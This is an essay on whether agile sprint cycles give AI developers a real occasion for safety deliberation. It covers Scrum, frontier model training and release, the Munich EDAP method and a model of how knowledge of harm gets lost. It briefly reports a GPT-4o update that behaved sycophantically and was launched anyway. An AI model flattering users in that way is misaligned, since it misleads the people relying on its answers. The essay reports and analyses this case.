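# Agile sprint cycles and safety deliberation at AI developers

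## How a sprint works and how a frontier model is built

Agile software development is one of the most common ways to run a software project. Teams work in short cycles of fixed length, each ending with a working piece of the product and a decision about what to do next. Because the cycles bring a team together every few weeks, some ethicists consider them a good occasion for developers to deliberate about harm. Critics reply that a scheduled discussion with a deadline soon becomes a formality.

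The argument began with ordinary software. Frontier developers train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and each model needs weeks or months of computation before anyone can use it. How far the argument applies to these developers depends on how much their work resembles a sprint.

### One sprint, from backlog to retrospective

Scrum is the most common agile method. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland developed it in the early 1990s and set out its current rules in *The 2020 Scrum Guide*. A Scrum team typically has ten or fewer members, in three roles. The product owner, who must be one person, not a committee, decides what the product needs next and in what order. The developers, who may include designers, analysts and researchers as well as programmers, build it. The Scrum master coaches the team, removes obstacles and keeps each meeting within its timebox, a time limit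 set in advance.

Suppose such a team is building a booking app for a clinic. The product owner keeps a product backlog, an ordered list of everything the app still lacks, such as text-message reminders, a way to cancel, and a faster search. A sprint, the fixed period in which the team finishes a usable piece of work, opens with a planning meeting. The product owner proposes ways to make the app more valuable, and the team agrees on a goal, such as letting patients cancel without phoning. The developers choose the backlog items they believe they can finish and break them into tasks of a day or less. Then they build, usually for two to four weeks and never for more than a month. They meet for fifteen minutes a day to compare progress with the goal. If the work turns out harder than expected, they can renegotiate its scope with the product owner, but nobody may make a change that endangers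 the goal.

Each sprint delivers an increment, a working addition to the product. A backlog item becomes part of an increment only when it meets the definition of done, a set of conditions that the team or its organisation has agreed on in advance. For the clinic, the conditions might be that the cancel button passes its automated tests and a second developer has read the code. If the button does not meet them, the team cannot release or even present it, and the item returns to the backlog. A safety requirement would be most binding in Scrum as part of the definition of done.

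At the sprint review that follows, the team shows its work to stakeholders and discusses with them what should come next. Schwaber and Sutherland write that the review is never "a gate to releasing value", and a team may ship an increment before it. Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024) observe in *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* that sprints for complex systems tend to end in a demonstration. The sprint then closes with a retrospective, in which the team discusses how it worked and what it should change, and the next sprint starts at once.

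Schwaber and Sutherland cap the length of each meeting for a one-month sprint and say only that shorter sprints usually need less time. The last column shows the caps reduced in proportion to sprint length, which gives the customary four hours for planning.

| Meeting | What it is for | Limit, four-week or one-month sprint | Limit, two-week sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint planning | Choosing the goal and the work | 8 hours | 4 hours |
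| Daily Scrum | Adjusting the plan for the next day | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sprint review | Inspecting the result with stakeholders | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Sprint retrospective | Improving how the team works | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |

Over two weeks with ten working days, this comes to at most ten hours of meetings. A team that wants to discuss harm without adding a meeting has to fit the discussion into those hours, where it competes for time with everything else on the agenda.

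Scrum is older than the text that gave agile development its name. Seventeen software developers, including Schwaber and Sutherland, signed that text in 2001. *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001) ranks individuals and interactions above processes and tools, working software above comprehensive documentation, customer collaboration above contract negotiation, and responding to change above following a plan. The signatories still valued the lower-ranked items, but less.

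Neither the four values nor the twelve *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto* mention the public interest. The principles make customer satisfaction the highest priority and working software the primary measure of progress. Neither text gives a role to people harmed by a product they never bought or used. Scrum allows a product owner to include such people as stakeholders but doesn't require it. The low priority given to documentation also matters, because outsiders would need a written record to check later which risks a team had considered.

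### From training data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI model into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. They then pretrain the model on this data, from which it learns patterns and broad knowledge. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which later stages refine.

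The leading companies publish little about what happens during those weeks. But the K2 Team, an open developer at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released the logs, data and code for six models along with a long technical account, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The institute is not one of the leading closed laboratories, so its timings are only a guide to the general shape of the process.

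Pretraining uses most of the computation, so the K2 Team settled its key choices beforehand through small experiments. During the run, a monitoring program checked the model's prediction error every thirty minutes and returned training to an earlier saved copy, called a checkpoint, if the error jumped. The team made one large change to the plan, altering the mixture of data after about 7 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). A pretraining run therefore leaves some room for responding to change, but it doesn't produce an increment. Developers can test a half-trained checkpoint, and the K2 Team kept some for that purpose, but they can't give one to a customer for feedback.

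The K2 Team then continued training the model in four steps, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and tested it after each step. This stage, which the team calls mid-training, also increased the amount of text the model can take in at once.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for successful behaviour (reinforcement learning). Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between training and testing until the results meet the specification. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one in a few minutes. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, including unfamiliar formats for agent tasks, and the team addressed these gaps with a last round of fine-tuning.

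All this took 13.3 days of running time, 4.7 for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for fine-tuning. The calendar time was longer, because this total, though close to a two-week sprint, excludes data preparation, trial experiments and waiting for machines. Post-training looks like the most agile part of model development, less because of its length than because developers repeatedly build something, inspect it and adjust it.

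After post-training, a company has to choose which version to put forward for launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company did this for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Staff tested many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into a single candidate and evaluated it. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding, and experienced staff spent long sessions talking to the model to get a sense of how it behaved. Safety evaluations focused mainly on malicious use, and outside testers also took part for frontier models. If the candidate still looked good, a small number of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

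OpenAI gives no length for this stage. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the trade-off between short and long access for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities. A short window suits release deadlines and is enough to find obvious weaknesses. A long one gives evaluators time to design, adapt and debug their tests, but it may delay the launch. Evaluators may also end up testing a different version from the one the public gets, because developers may still change the model significantly in the twenty business days before release.

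Companies also deploy models to their own staff, often before any public release. A review tied to public release can therefore come after employees have been relying on the model for some time. There seems to be no published figure for how long internal deployment usually lasts.

After release, developers watch how people use the model and keep adjusting it, mostly through further fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pretraining. In roughly the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks, and each involved new post-training. A company therefore pretrains a base model once but may put it through post-training, candidate selection and evaluation many times. A review in every cycle would cover these later stages repeatedly but barely cover the months of pretraining.

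### How frontier developers organise the work

First-hand accounts of daily practice are scarce, and the most useful ones concern OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, published recollections soon after leaving. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (2025), French-Owen said that eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market managers and a project manager built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks, and that they worked until eleven most nights.

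French-Owen calls this "the Codex sprint", in a passage that Gizmodo's *An Engineer’s Diary Reveals the Human Cost* quotes. "Sprint" has its everyday meaning here, not its Scrum meaning. Seven weeks is well over Scrum's one-month limit, and seventeen people are more than the usual Scrum team. The late nights also fit poorly with the agile principle that a team should work at a pace it could keep up indefinitely. The episode does share two features with agile practice: a small group with mixed skills and a very short time from first code to launch.

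Work on the models themselves follows a looser pattern. In an extract reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), French-Owen explains that most ideas start as small experiments and that the promising ones go into a bigger training run. Ideas get into that run based on their results, and he describes nothing like an ordered backlog managed by a product owner. He says the big run is more like engineering a giant distributed computer system, with odd failures that nobody expected. The K2 Team also runs cheap trials first and then makes a large commitment that is expensive to revisit.

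AI has increased the volume of work that passes through such a cycle. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes an internal product that three engineers, later seven, built by directing Codex, starting from a repository with no human-written code. After five months the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per working day. This is one product with some hundreds of internal users, and it doesn't show what share of the company's code AI writes. At that rate, three engineers merge about 105 changes in a two-week sprint, and a two-hour sprint review would leave little more than a minute for each. The review could still cover what the product now does, but it probably couldn't rely on the people in the room having read the changes.

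None of these accounts mentions a product owner, a sprint backlog or a retrospective, and there is no public evidence that any frontier developer uses formal Scrum to build its models. Hundt and colleagues report that agile methods are in active use in AI and robotics, but their claim covers a wide field of universities and firms. Some product teams inside the large AI companies may well use Scrum, though a team that adopted only the two-week cycle would not qualify, since Schwaber and Sutherland hold that Scrum "exists only in its entirety". The fair comparison is with short cycles and release reviews in general, which here means repeated rounds of post-training, frequent updates and a decision before each launch. Arguments that depend on a particular Scrum role or meeting apply only where a frontier developer has an equivalent.

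### Deliberating about safety and testing for it

Safety deliberation means weighing reasons about possible harm in a way that can change what a company builds, releases or stops. People who argue about a risk when the launch can no longer be changed are not deliberating, because their argument cannot affect the outcome. Postponing a launch only because an automated check failed may be right, but it is not deliberation either, since nobody weighed any reasons.

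Safety testing differs from safety deliberation. A test yields a measurement, such as how often a model gives usable help with a cyberattack. Someone still has to judge whether the test covers the harm that matters, how high a rate is too high, and what to do about it. Under OpenAI's 2025 procedure, some safety evaluations could block a launch, and staff had done most of the deliberation for these earlier, when they set the passing threshold. OpenAI used evaluations of hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mainly to track progress. These did not block a launch directly, so a poor score could be recorded without changing the decision. When a GPT-4o update scored well but some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, no test could settle the conflict. OpenAI had to decide which evidence deserved more weight, and it launched the update. The company later called that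 the wrong decision, but it still counts as deliberation because the definition includes bad judgement as well as good.

The K2 Team's training log contains a small parallel, though it concerns the stability of a training run rather than harm. During pretraining, the model's error kept jumping at nearly the same place. The run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier one. In *K2-Horizon*, the team explains that it deliberately leaves this loop without a guard, because repeated failure at one step signals that an engineer should step in and decide how far to go back. The automatic check could have repeated indefinitely. A safety test in every cycle can also repeat without changing the plan, unless some result requires a person with authority to reconsider it.

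Hundt and colleagues add a pause to their version of Scrum, which a wide range of stakeholders can call. The team then reviews the concern and records the options and the course it took, and ending the project is a serious possibility. In standard Scrum, only the product owner, the person accountable for the product's value, can cancel a sprint, and the only reason Schwaber and Sutherland give for cancelling is that the sprint's goal has become obsolete.

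## The argument that agile teams are well placed to deliberate on ethics

A group of researchers in Munich argues that agile teams are unusually well placed to weigh possible harms, even though standard Scrum has no meeting at which they must do so. The group worked on the question at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) until the end of 2025, according to bidt's *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)*. Its members were the philosophers Niina Zuber and Julian Nida-Rümelin, the behavioural economist Jan Gogoll, and the computer scientists Alexander Pretschner and Severin Kacianka. Kacianka also helped write the version of Scrum with a pause that stakeholders can call. The group turned to agile methods partly because they thought codes of conduct, the usual remedy, gave engineers too little guidance.

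### Why a code of conduct is not enough

A code of conduct lists values that engineers should respect, such as privacy, fairness and transparency. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 84 such documents on AI, of which 73 mention transparency and 6 mention solidarity. It is easy to agree on such values, because engineers can claim that many incompatible designs respect the same one. Gogoll and colleagues call this underdetermination.

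Deliberation matters most when two values conflict. Suppose a team scores every feasible version of an app on privacy and transparency. It can discard any version if another scores higher on one value and at least as high on the other. Among the remaining versions, which economists call the efficiency frontier, more privacy always means less transparency. A code of ethics that lists both values gives no reason to prefer one of these versions to another, and the right choice depends on how the app will be used. People might accept constant location tracking of professional athletes to catch doping, but be appalled by the same tracking in a navigation app.

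Gogoll and colleagues expect engineers in this position to fall into bad habits. They may pick whichever value is easiest to satisfy, stop caring about the code of ethics, look for suitable values after the product is finished, or go with their gut feeling. Some evidence suggests that codes change little. In a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, telling participants to use the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code had no observed effect on their decisions in short hypothetical cases. An experiment of this kind can't test the effect of spending years in a profession with a strong code.

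The case against using a code of ethics as a decision procedure is strong, but the ACM doesn't offer its code as one and warns that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". A code can still rule out some options, and it gives an employee something to cite in an argument with a manager. The Munich group keeps codes as a starting point and wants engineers to practise deliberation as a skill. Some engineers already have to deliberate without any preparation. Gogoll and colleagues mention that in a few "right to be forgotten" requests to Google, an engineer flagged the request as a bug and in effect decided the matter without a final legal review.

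In *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020) describe ethical deliberation as weighing reasons and options to reach a well-founded decision. They add that more knowledge doesn't necessarily make the decision better. Their definition is close to that of safety deliberation, but it doesn't require that the result can change what the company builds, releases or stops. Several objections to their argument concern that requirement.

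### Five premises and their weak points

The simplest premise is that agile methods are already widespread. In a 2020 survey by the software company Digital.ai, 95% of respondents said their organisation practised agile development, although the group suspects that many adopt only parts of it. Changing how a company manages its work takes money and time, so an ethics procedure is more likely to succeed if it fits into existing meetings. A team would lose little by trying a discussion of harm after one daily meeting each fortnight, or by writing user stories (requirements told from a user's point of view) about the experience of minorities.

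But an idea that is easy to introduce may not work. In its summary of the group's method, bidt promises that it will fit into existing processes "without significant additional work". In an interview with bidt about the finished project, Gogoll said that ethics needs time, resources and incentives, and that it is difficult where developers pursue only efficiency or time-to-market. These two statements are difficult to reconcile. The argument's premise also may not hold for frontier developers, who are not known to use formal Scrum.

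The argument also relies on flat hierarchies. A developer can see an ethical problem deep in the code that managers may miss. But developers who only carry out orders have little reason to look for such problems and tend to leave critical thinking to others. Agile teams decide for themselves how to build a feature, and the group expects this autonomy to make them feel responsible for the result. The group cites a laboratory experiment by Stein and Untertrifaller in which workers who preferred an ethical workplace performed better when they were responsible for it than when it was imposed on them. This finding doesn't show that responsibility makes people more likely to notice harm.

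The main weakness of this argument is that being free to choose how to build a feature does not give a team the power to decide whether to build it. The product owner still decides the order of the work. Team members also differ in influence. Zuber and colleagues observe that the unspoken ethics of superiors, or of a rhetorically strong minority, very often prevail in design decisions. A flat hierarchy removes the superiors, but a rhetorically strong minority can still prevail.

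Gogoll and colleagues also argue that agile teams are well placed to deliberate because they mix skills and talk constantly, so each member knows roughly what the others are doing. This helps them notice problems that arise where two parts of the software meet. They also don't need a special ethics meeting among people who barely know each other. However, a close team can share a blind spot, and the people most at risk from a product often take no part in the team's discussions. Some ethicists therefore want a trained ethicist on every development team. Gogoll and colleagues consider this too expensive and doubt that enough ethicists know software, but they accept that teams will need outside experts for particular products.

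Working increments are supposed to keep the discussion concrete, because a team that can try out a half-finished product is less likely to drift into speculation. Zuber and colleagues call this techno-ethical realism. It gives priority to problems that come with a technology however it is used, such as privacy in any system that needs large amounts of data. Increments are much less helpful for harms that appear only at scale or after long use. Their method includes a type of bias that arises once people use a system in real life, but in their worked example they can say only that it would appear over time.

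The last premise is that sprints give deliberation an endpoint. Ethical debate can go on forever, and a team that keeps looking for the perfect answer never ships anything. The group draws on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for the first option that is good enough. A planning meeting with a four-hour timebox forces the team either to decide or to deliberately carry the question into the next sprint.

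This is the most double-edged of the five premises, because a timebox ends the discussion whether or not anyone has answered the question. If the team carries the question forward, the work may also go ahead without an answer. The group later added a sensible safeguard, under which a team that can't agree during planning leaves the feature out of the sprint and hands it back to the product owner with the points in dispute. This works for a feature that the team can set aside, but not for a worry about the whole model it is already training.

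By the end of the project, the group was making a more cautious claim. bidt's closing account still describes agile methods as particularly suitable, but adds that ethical development requires time, responsibility, room for communication and suitable process structures as well as good will. Scrum can supply the meetings and the structure, but it doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for harm or give them extra time to think about it.

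### The EDAP method on a call-centre tool

The group's method is Ethical Deliberation for Agile Processes (EDAP). Zuber and colleagues set it out in eight phases, and Pretschner (2023), in *Software Can Do Wrong*, condensed it to five activities. The 2020 version includes a small example that also fits the five activities reasonably well. In it, a call centre that already records conversations to train its staff asks a development team to add sentiment analysis (software that estimates a speaker's emotions) so that trainers can find aggressive calls quickly.

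The team begins with a descriptive system analysis. It lists everyone who affects the tool or is affected by it, including customers, call-centre staff and the people in charge of training, and notes the technical options.

In the value analysis, the team collects the values at stake without judging them yet. Codes of conduct help with this. Pretschner separates the company's or profession's values from those that come with the technology, data, field of use or particular context. At the call centre, the works council that represents the staff would be one source of these values.

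Techno-ethical deliberation turns these values into requirements, and the requirements into technical mechanisms. In the past, the call centre has used all legally available data to measure staff performance, and there was once a case of illegal use. The software also makes mistakes. Zuber and colleagues give an accuracy of at most 77.1% for machine learning, compared with 85.7% for people. The works council defends the employees' privacy, while the trainers represent the company's interest in profit. A team might require that nobody can use the scores to rate employees, and meet that requirement by deleting each score once a trainer has heard the call.

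If the conflict remains, the team carries out an ethical system review, in which it compares arguments based on duty, consequences and professional character. One member might argue that privacy deserves absolute protection, another that the company's success justifies small compromises, and a third that a data scandal would damage the company too.

In the final step, verification, the team works out which test cases would show that the system meets the chosen standards, and how much effort those tests would take.

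Zuber and colleagues offer two sample conclusions for the weighing stage. In one, the team puts the client's welfare above an unlikely misuse. In the other, it doesn't want its name on a product that someone could use to violate human dignity. A team could reach either conclusion and still have followed the whole procedure. Zuber and colleagues mainly want the reasons to be explicit and outsiders to be able to follow them. This is a gain, because agile methods give documentation a low priority, but a well-documented decision can still be a bad one.

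The project's final framework has three stages: identifying what is ethically relevant, weighing it, and building the result into the software and the way the team works. Gogoll and Zuber (2026) bring the project's results together in an open-access textbook, *Introduction to Ethical Software Development*.

### Cards and value sensitive design

ECCOLA, a method by Ville Vakkuri and colleagues, is much easier to learn. It is a deck of cards, each about an ethical issue with a technology such as AI. In every iteration, the team chooses the cards that seem most relevant to the work ahead and discusses them. The Munich group approves of using a format that software engineers know, but objects that ECCOLA leaves out the reasons for considering one value and not another, so a good discussion depends on happening to look at the right card at the right moment.

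The team chooses its cards on purpose, so "luck" is a little unfair. The more serious problem is that people choose what they already think is relevant, so a harm that nobody suspects may never come up. EDAP's inventory of values, drawn from several sources, should make that less likely. But EDAP relies on judgement just as much when it comes to weighing the values. The group itself holds that people can reason this way but can't write the reasoning down as a procedure.

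EDAP's thoroughness makes it harder to use. In *Integration moralischer Anforderungen in den agilen Entwicklungsprozess KI-basierter Anwendungen*, Haas and Sessler (2022) find its language too academic and expect companies to find EDAP cumbersome. They also complain that it supplies moral questions for each phase without explaining how to turn the answers into software. Their criticism concerns the eight-phase version, and the later versions are at least shorter.

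Both methods draw partly on value sensitive design, an older approach in which designers consider human values throughout the design process. Steven Umbrello and Olivia Gambelin have fitted its techniques into agile work, and the Munich group broadly agrees with them. But Hussain, Shahin and colleagues (2021), in *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?*, report that value sensitive design has mostly stayed within research on human–computer interaction and hasn't become established in everyday software development. Strenge and Schack propose another method, Agile Worth-Oriented Systems Engineering, which they demonstrated on smart glasses that support elderly people and people with disabilities.

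### What the trials found

A demonstration shows that a team can use a method, but to show that the method helps, researchers need to find out what would have happened without it. Evidence on that is limited.

Haas and Sessler tried their approach at Worms University of Applied Sciences, where they both work. During a twelve-week course, a Scrum team of eight was building a diary app in which teenagers aged 14 to 16 would record themselves talking and AI would analyse how their technical vocabulary developed. Haas and Sessler added "moral stories" to the backlog, which are user stories with an ethical purpose and their own acceptance criteria. One called for typed entries for participants who can't speak. Another covered participants with basic German, and a third covered people with anomic aphasia, who have trouble finding words. The third story required the recording to allow for pauses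 and the app to pass an entry to a teacher if the AI analysis ran into problems.

The team discussed these stories in its ordinary meetings. The product owner added a question to the daily meeting, where a developer would say which solution seemed morally right and ask what the others thought. People with disabilities came to the sprint review and tried the app. The team also held three sessions on moral questions. In the first, the developers realised they still found it hard to understand the needs of teenagers with disabilities, so they planned to interview three of them.

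At the end, the team reported that it had got on well or very well with the process. Haas and Sessler asked whether the members would have considered social and moral aspects at all without support from the product owner and the Scrum master. Seven answered "maybe" and one "no". The client was satisfied and expected the app to be more successful because of the moral requirements.

Haas and Sessler take this as first evidence that their additions can help. The evidence is weak because there was no comparison team, and people answered the key question by guessing what they would have done in other circumstances. Nobody measured whether the app was less harmful. The client had also supported inclusion for years, and the product owner wrote the moral stories after talking to the client, before the first sprint began. The trial may therefore be better evidence for the value of good requirements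 at the start than for the value of deliberation during sprints.

The method can also easily narrow the discussion. Haas and Sessler consider it out of place to fundamentally question a moral story once detailed planning has begun, and they want the Scrum master to cut short sprawling debates about moral principles. All three published stories are about who can use the app. An ordinary user story does let teenagers delete a recording or decide whether to release it for analysis. But whether AI should analyse teenagers' speech at all is a different kind of question, and there is little room to raise it once the sprints are under way.

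Hussain and colleagues spent twelve months studying the IT unit of a major public organisation as it adopted the Scaled Agile Framework, a system for coordinating many agile teams. They identified five places where human values could enter the work: documents and other artefacts, roles, meetings, practices and culture. They suggested adapting existing elements, such as user stories and the product owner's role, and adding new ones, including a "values champion" and a regular "values conversation". The study was exploratory and did not test whether these interventions lead to different software.

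A more convincing trial would give similar projects to several teams, let only some of them use the method, and ask outsiders to judge the results without knowing which teams had used it. It would also count how often a discussion changed or stopped a piece of work, which satisfaction surveys don't measure.

### How far the argument reaches a frontier model

The group doesn't claim that agile methods suit every project. They work best for a small team whose requirements keep changing, as with a website or a phone app. They are harder to use when many teams depend on one another, or when the law requires detailed documentation, as it does for medical devices and cars. They are also harder to use for products with hardware, because the company often has to settle the specifications long before software development begins. Even in favourable conditions, agile work needs capable and motivated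 people, and some developers find the meetings a burden.

Several of these limits apply to frontier model development. The people who prepare the data, pretrain the model, post-train it and evaluate it all depend on one another's work. Pretraining also resembles hardware development, because developers settle the main choices beforehand. Scaling frameworks are one way to manage the dependence between groups. Hussain and colleagues describe a basic setup in which 5 to 12 teams of 7 to 9 people, or 35 to 108 people in total, share a schedule. But they also cite a review that found little evidence about how companies use such frameworks. The documentation limit depends on which law applies to the developer, though anyone checking a model from outside will want written records regardless.

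Pretschner suggests treating the training of a model for a single purpose as one "virtual" sprint, with deliberation before and after it. This is plausible for the call centre's sentiment classifier, but a frontier model has no single purpose. Pretraining also produces no increment, so the team has little to discuss until the end, when the developer has already used most of the computation. The argument fits post-training much better, and the product features around a model better still.

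Gogoll and colleagues also limit which questions belong to the team, and explain this with the example of a robot that cares for elderly people. The last column of the table extends their scheme to a frontier model.

| Level | Question about the care robot | Who decides | Equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Should robots care for elderly people? | Society | Should anyone build systems this capable? |
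| Company strategy | Should we build one, and with what business model? | The company | Should we train a more capable model? |
| Product concept | What should the robot be able to do? | The project team | What should the model be able to do? |
| Development | How do we build the features within these limits? | The development team | How do we train and test the model within the plan? |

On this view, the developers of the care robot can blur the video to protect a patient's privacy, but they don't decide whether such robots should exist. The group likewise argues that engineers can consider the technology of a war drone without settling what makes a war just, because that question is political.

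There is a good case for this division. A team that had to resolve the ethics of war in every sprint could not finish its work, and nobody elected the engineers to resolve it. But the division is not clean, because theories of just war also cover how armies fight, including the duty to spare civilians. Engineering partly determines how often a drone mistakes a civilian for a soldier and whether a person must confirm each strike, so the team's work affects whether anyone can fight justly with the weapon, even if the team cannot say whether the war itself is just.

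The division also assumes that management has already considered the ethical questions. Gogoll and colleagues write that it has "(hopefully)" pondered them by the time a project reaches the developers. They give engineers a duty to check if a major issue seems to have been overlooked, and regard this as a positive form of whistleblowing. Five months earlier, Zuber and colleagues, from the same group, had left it to the development team to decide whether a system should be built at all.

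The order of the levels also breaks down for frontier models. The makers of a care robot can largely decide what it should do before they build it, but a frontier developer discovers part of what its model can do by testing it after training. The people running those tests may be the first to learn something that bears on whether the company should release the model or train the next one. They work at the lowest level in Gogoll and colleagues' scheme, and other people make both decisions.

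## Flat hierarchies: who can raise a concern and who can stop a release

A developer's concern can stop a release only if someone notices the problem, someone with influence believes it is real, and someone has the authority to hold the release back. A team can easily meet one of these conditions without the others, even though calling it "flat" suggests that it meets all three.

Suppose the clinic's booking app keeps a patient's data for 72 hours after the patient deletes it. The developer who wrote that code may see it only as a way to make the app faster. If the developer does notice a privacy problem and raises it, the product owner may hear a remark about storage settings and put it low in the backlog. Even if the product owner takes it seriously, a manager can still insist on releasing the app on Friday. A flat team mainly helps the developer's concern get taken seriously, because colleagues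 of equal rank have less reason to dismiss one another's concerns. It does little to help the developer notice the problem, and it doesn't change the manager's authority.

Gogoll and colleagues set limits on a team's questions. The limits suit one of their examples, in which a team has to keep birds off a property and can compare ways to do it. The limits are less useful to an engineer who thinks a product shouldn't ship at all.

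### Why knowledge of harm gets lost

Gogoll (2026), a member of the Munich group, argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that companies often have the knowledge they need to avoid a harm but fail to get it to where the decision is made, even when everyone means well. Gogoll attributes this failure to three mechanisms: dispersed knowledge, missing categories and discounted testimony.

The idea of dispersed knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather all the local knowledge an economy depends on. Markets work without a planner because prices summarize this knowledge. Inside a company, budgets and performance figures summarize it imperfectly, and nothing does so for ethical matters. For example, a decision that violates users' privacy doesn't show up as a cost until the harm has happened.

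Gogoll illustrates this with an insurance company. A data engineer builds a pipeline that turns customers' addresses into demographic data about their neighbourhoods and feeds the result into a risk score. The engineer knows that this data correlates with race and income. The actuaries know that the score will set the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race and that using stand-ins for race is a legal grey area. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its fairness. No group knows all of this, so telling the engineer to report anything with ethical implications would not help much. The engineer needs to know what the other groups know to judge what is worth reporting.

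An engineer who has the facts can still miss the problem if they lack a category for it. Engineers are trained to ask whether a feature improves predictions, and the neighbourhood data does. That settles the engineering question, so nothing prompts the engineer to consider another description, such as automated discrimination. Experience may not help. A senior developer knows more about customers and regulation, but has also spent years sorting decisions into technical categories. Gogoll offers this last point as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

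Discounted testimony affects the engineer who does make the connection and speaks up. A manager may turn the warning into a measurement task, or pass it to the legal department, which doesn't understand the pipeline and advises the team to "proceed with caution". Colleagues may answer that they only build the model and the actuaries decide how to use it. Others may feel that ethics isn't part of an engineer's job. Gogoll accepts that it is broadly rational to trust people on the subjects their role covers, since nobody can check every claim from scratch. But warnings of this kind combine technical and ethical judgement, and the company trusts the engineer only on the technical part.

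Amy Edmondson's research found that people raise concerns more readily when they have psychological safety, the expectation that they can ask questions and admit problems without being punished or humiliated. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described organisations in which employees collectively keep quiet because they expect speaking up to be useless or risky. Psychological safety is probably the best argument for flat teams. It makes people more willing to speak, but it doesn't give them any say in the decision, so members of a team can feel safe raising warnings that have no effect.

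### Measuring the gap

Gogoll puts the three mechanisms into a small formal model. For a decision *d*, some relevant facts concern how the software works and others concern the setting in which people will use it. An ethically relevant relation links one fact of each kind. At the clinic, such a relation might link the 72-hour delay to the fact that some patients share a computer with a violent partner. R(d) is the set of all such relations.

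A relation is visible if at least one person in the organisation has access to all the facts it needs. It is recognised if such a person sees that it matters. Whether it affects the decision depends on uptake, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much weight a listener gives to the message. If uptake reaches a set threshold, the relation joins U(d), the set of relations that can shape the decision. The ethical knowledge gap is the share that never gets this far:

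G(d) = 1 − |U(d)| / |R(d)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". In the paper's example, a decision involves ten ethically relevant relations. Because knowledge is dispersed, only six are visible to anyone. People recognise three of the six, and one of the three gets enough uptake to influence the decision. G is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 0.9, meaning that 90% of the ethically relevant relations have no effect on the decision.

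Gogoll concludes from this that repairing only one of the three mechanisms "produces no net improvement". The paper's own numbers contradict that conclusion. If managers gave every recognised concern full weight and nothing else changed, three concerns would shape the decision instead of one, and G would fall to 0.7.

The table extends the example to the other possible repairs, assuming that each unrepaired stage still passes on the same share as before (six in ten, one in two, one in three). The fractions are therefore averages over many decisions.

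| What the company repairs | Visible | Recognised | Acted on | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Dispersal only | 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Recognition only | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Uptake only | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Dispersal and recognition | 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| Dispersal and uptake | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Recognition and uptake | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.40 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

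Each repair helps on its own, but none comes close to closing the gap. The strong claim would hold only if one of the unrepaired stages let nothing through, for example if nobody recognised any problem. The paper's weaker claim that no single measure can close the gap still holds. The table also somewhat supports the advice to design the repairs together, because each helps more once the others are in place. Full uptake adds two relations when it is the first repair made and almost seven when it is the last.

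Gogoll could reply that single repairs don't last, because developers who learn to see ethical problems will eventually stop mentioning them if managers ignore the problems. That is plausible, but the model doesn't include time, so the argument would have to rest on evidence from real companies.

The numbers are invented, and no company could calculate its own G, because it would have to count relations nobody has noticed. The formula also gives a trivial problem the same weight as a lethal one. The model describes quite well how concerns are noticed and believed, but it takes the power to stop a release for granted. A concern counts as effective once some listener in the organisation gives it enough weight, even if that listener has no authority.

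Drawing on the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, Gogoll also recommends giving ethical decision rights to the people who have the relevant knowledge, and adding controls. At a frontier developer, this would give the people who test a model some say in whether to release it.

### What Scrum repairs

By this standard, Scrum only partly fixes the problem. Gogoll thinks flat hierarchies help keep developers' concerns from being discounted, since a team that shares responsibility is more likely to trust a developer's ethical judgement. Scrum also consists largely of scheduled meetings, which provide occasions for discussion. But Gogoll writes that "the interpretive deficit is not a scheduling problem". Developers in a retrospective have the same vocabulary they had during the sprint. If they thought of the 72-hour delay as a performance setting when they wrote it, an hour of reflection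 won't make them see it as a privacy problem.

The product owner is better placed than anyone else in Scrum to connect what users need with what the team builds. Gogoll considers the role a single point of failure for the same reason. Product owners usually know the setting well but not the details of the code, and developers won't mention a detail if they don't see why it matters. Scrum makes this worse by requiring a single product owner. If that person misses a problem or discounts a warning, nobody else on the team is responsible for catching it.

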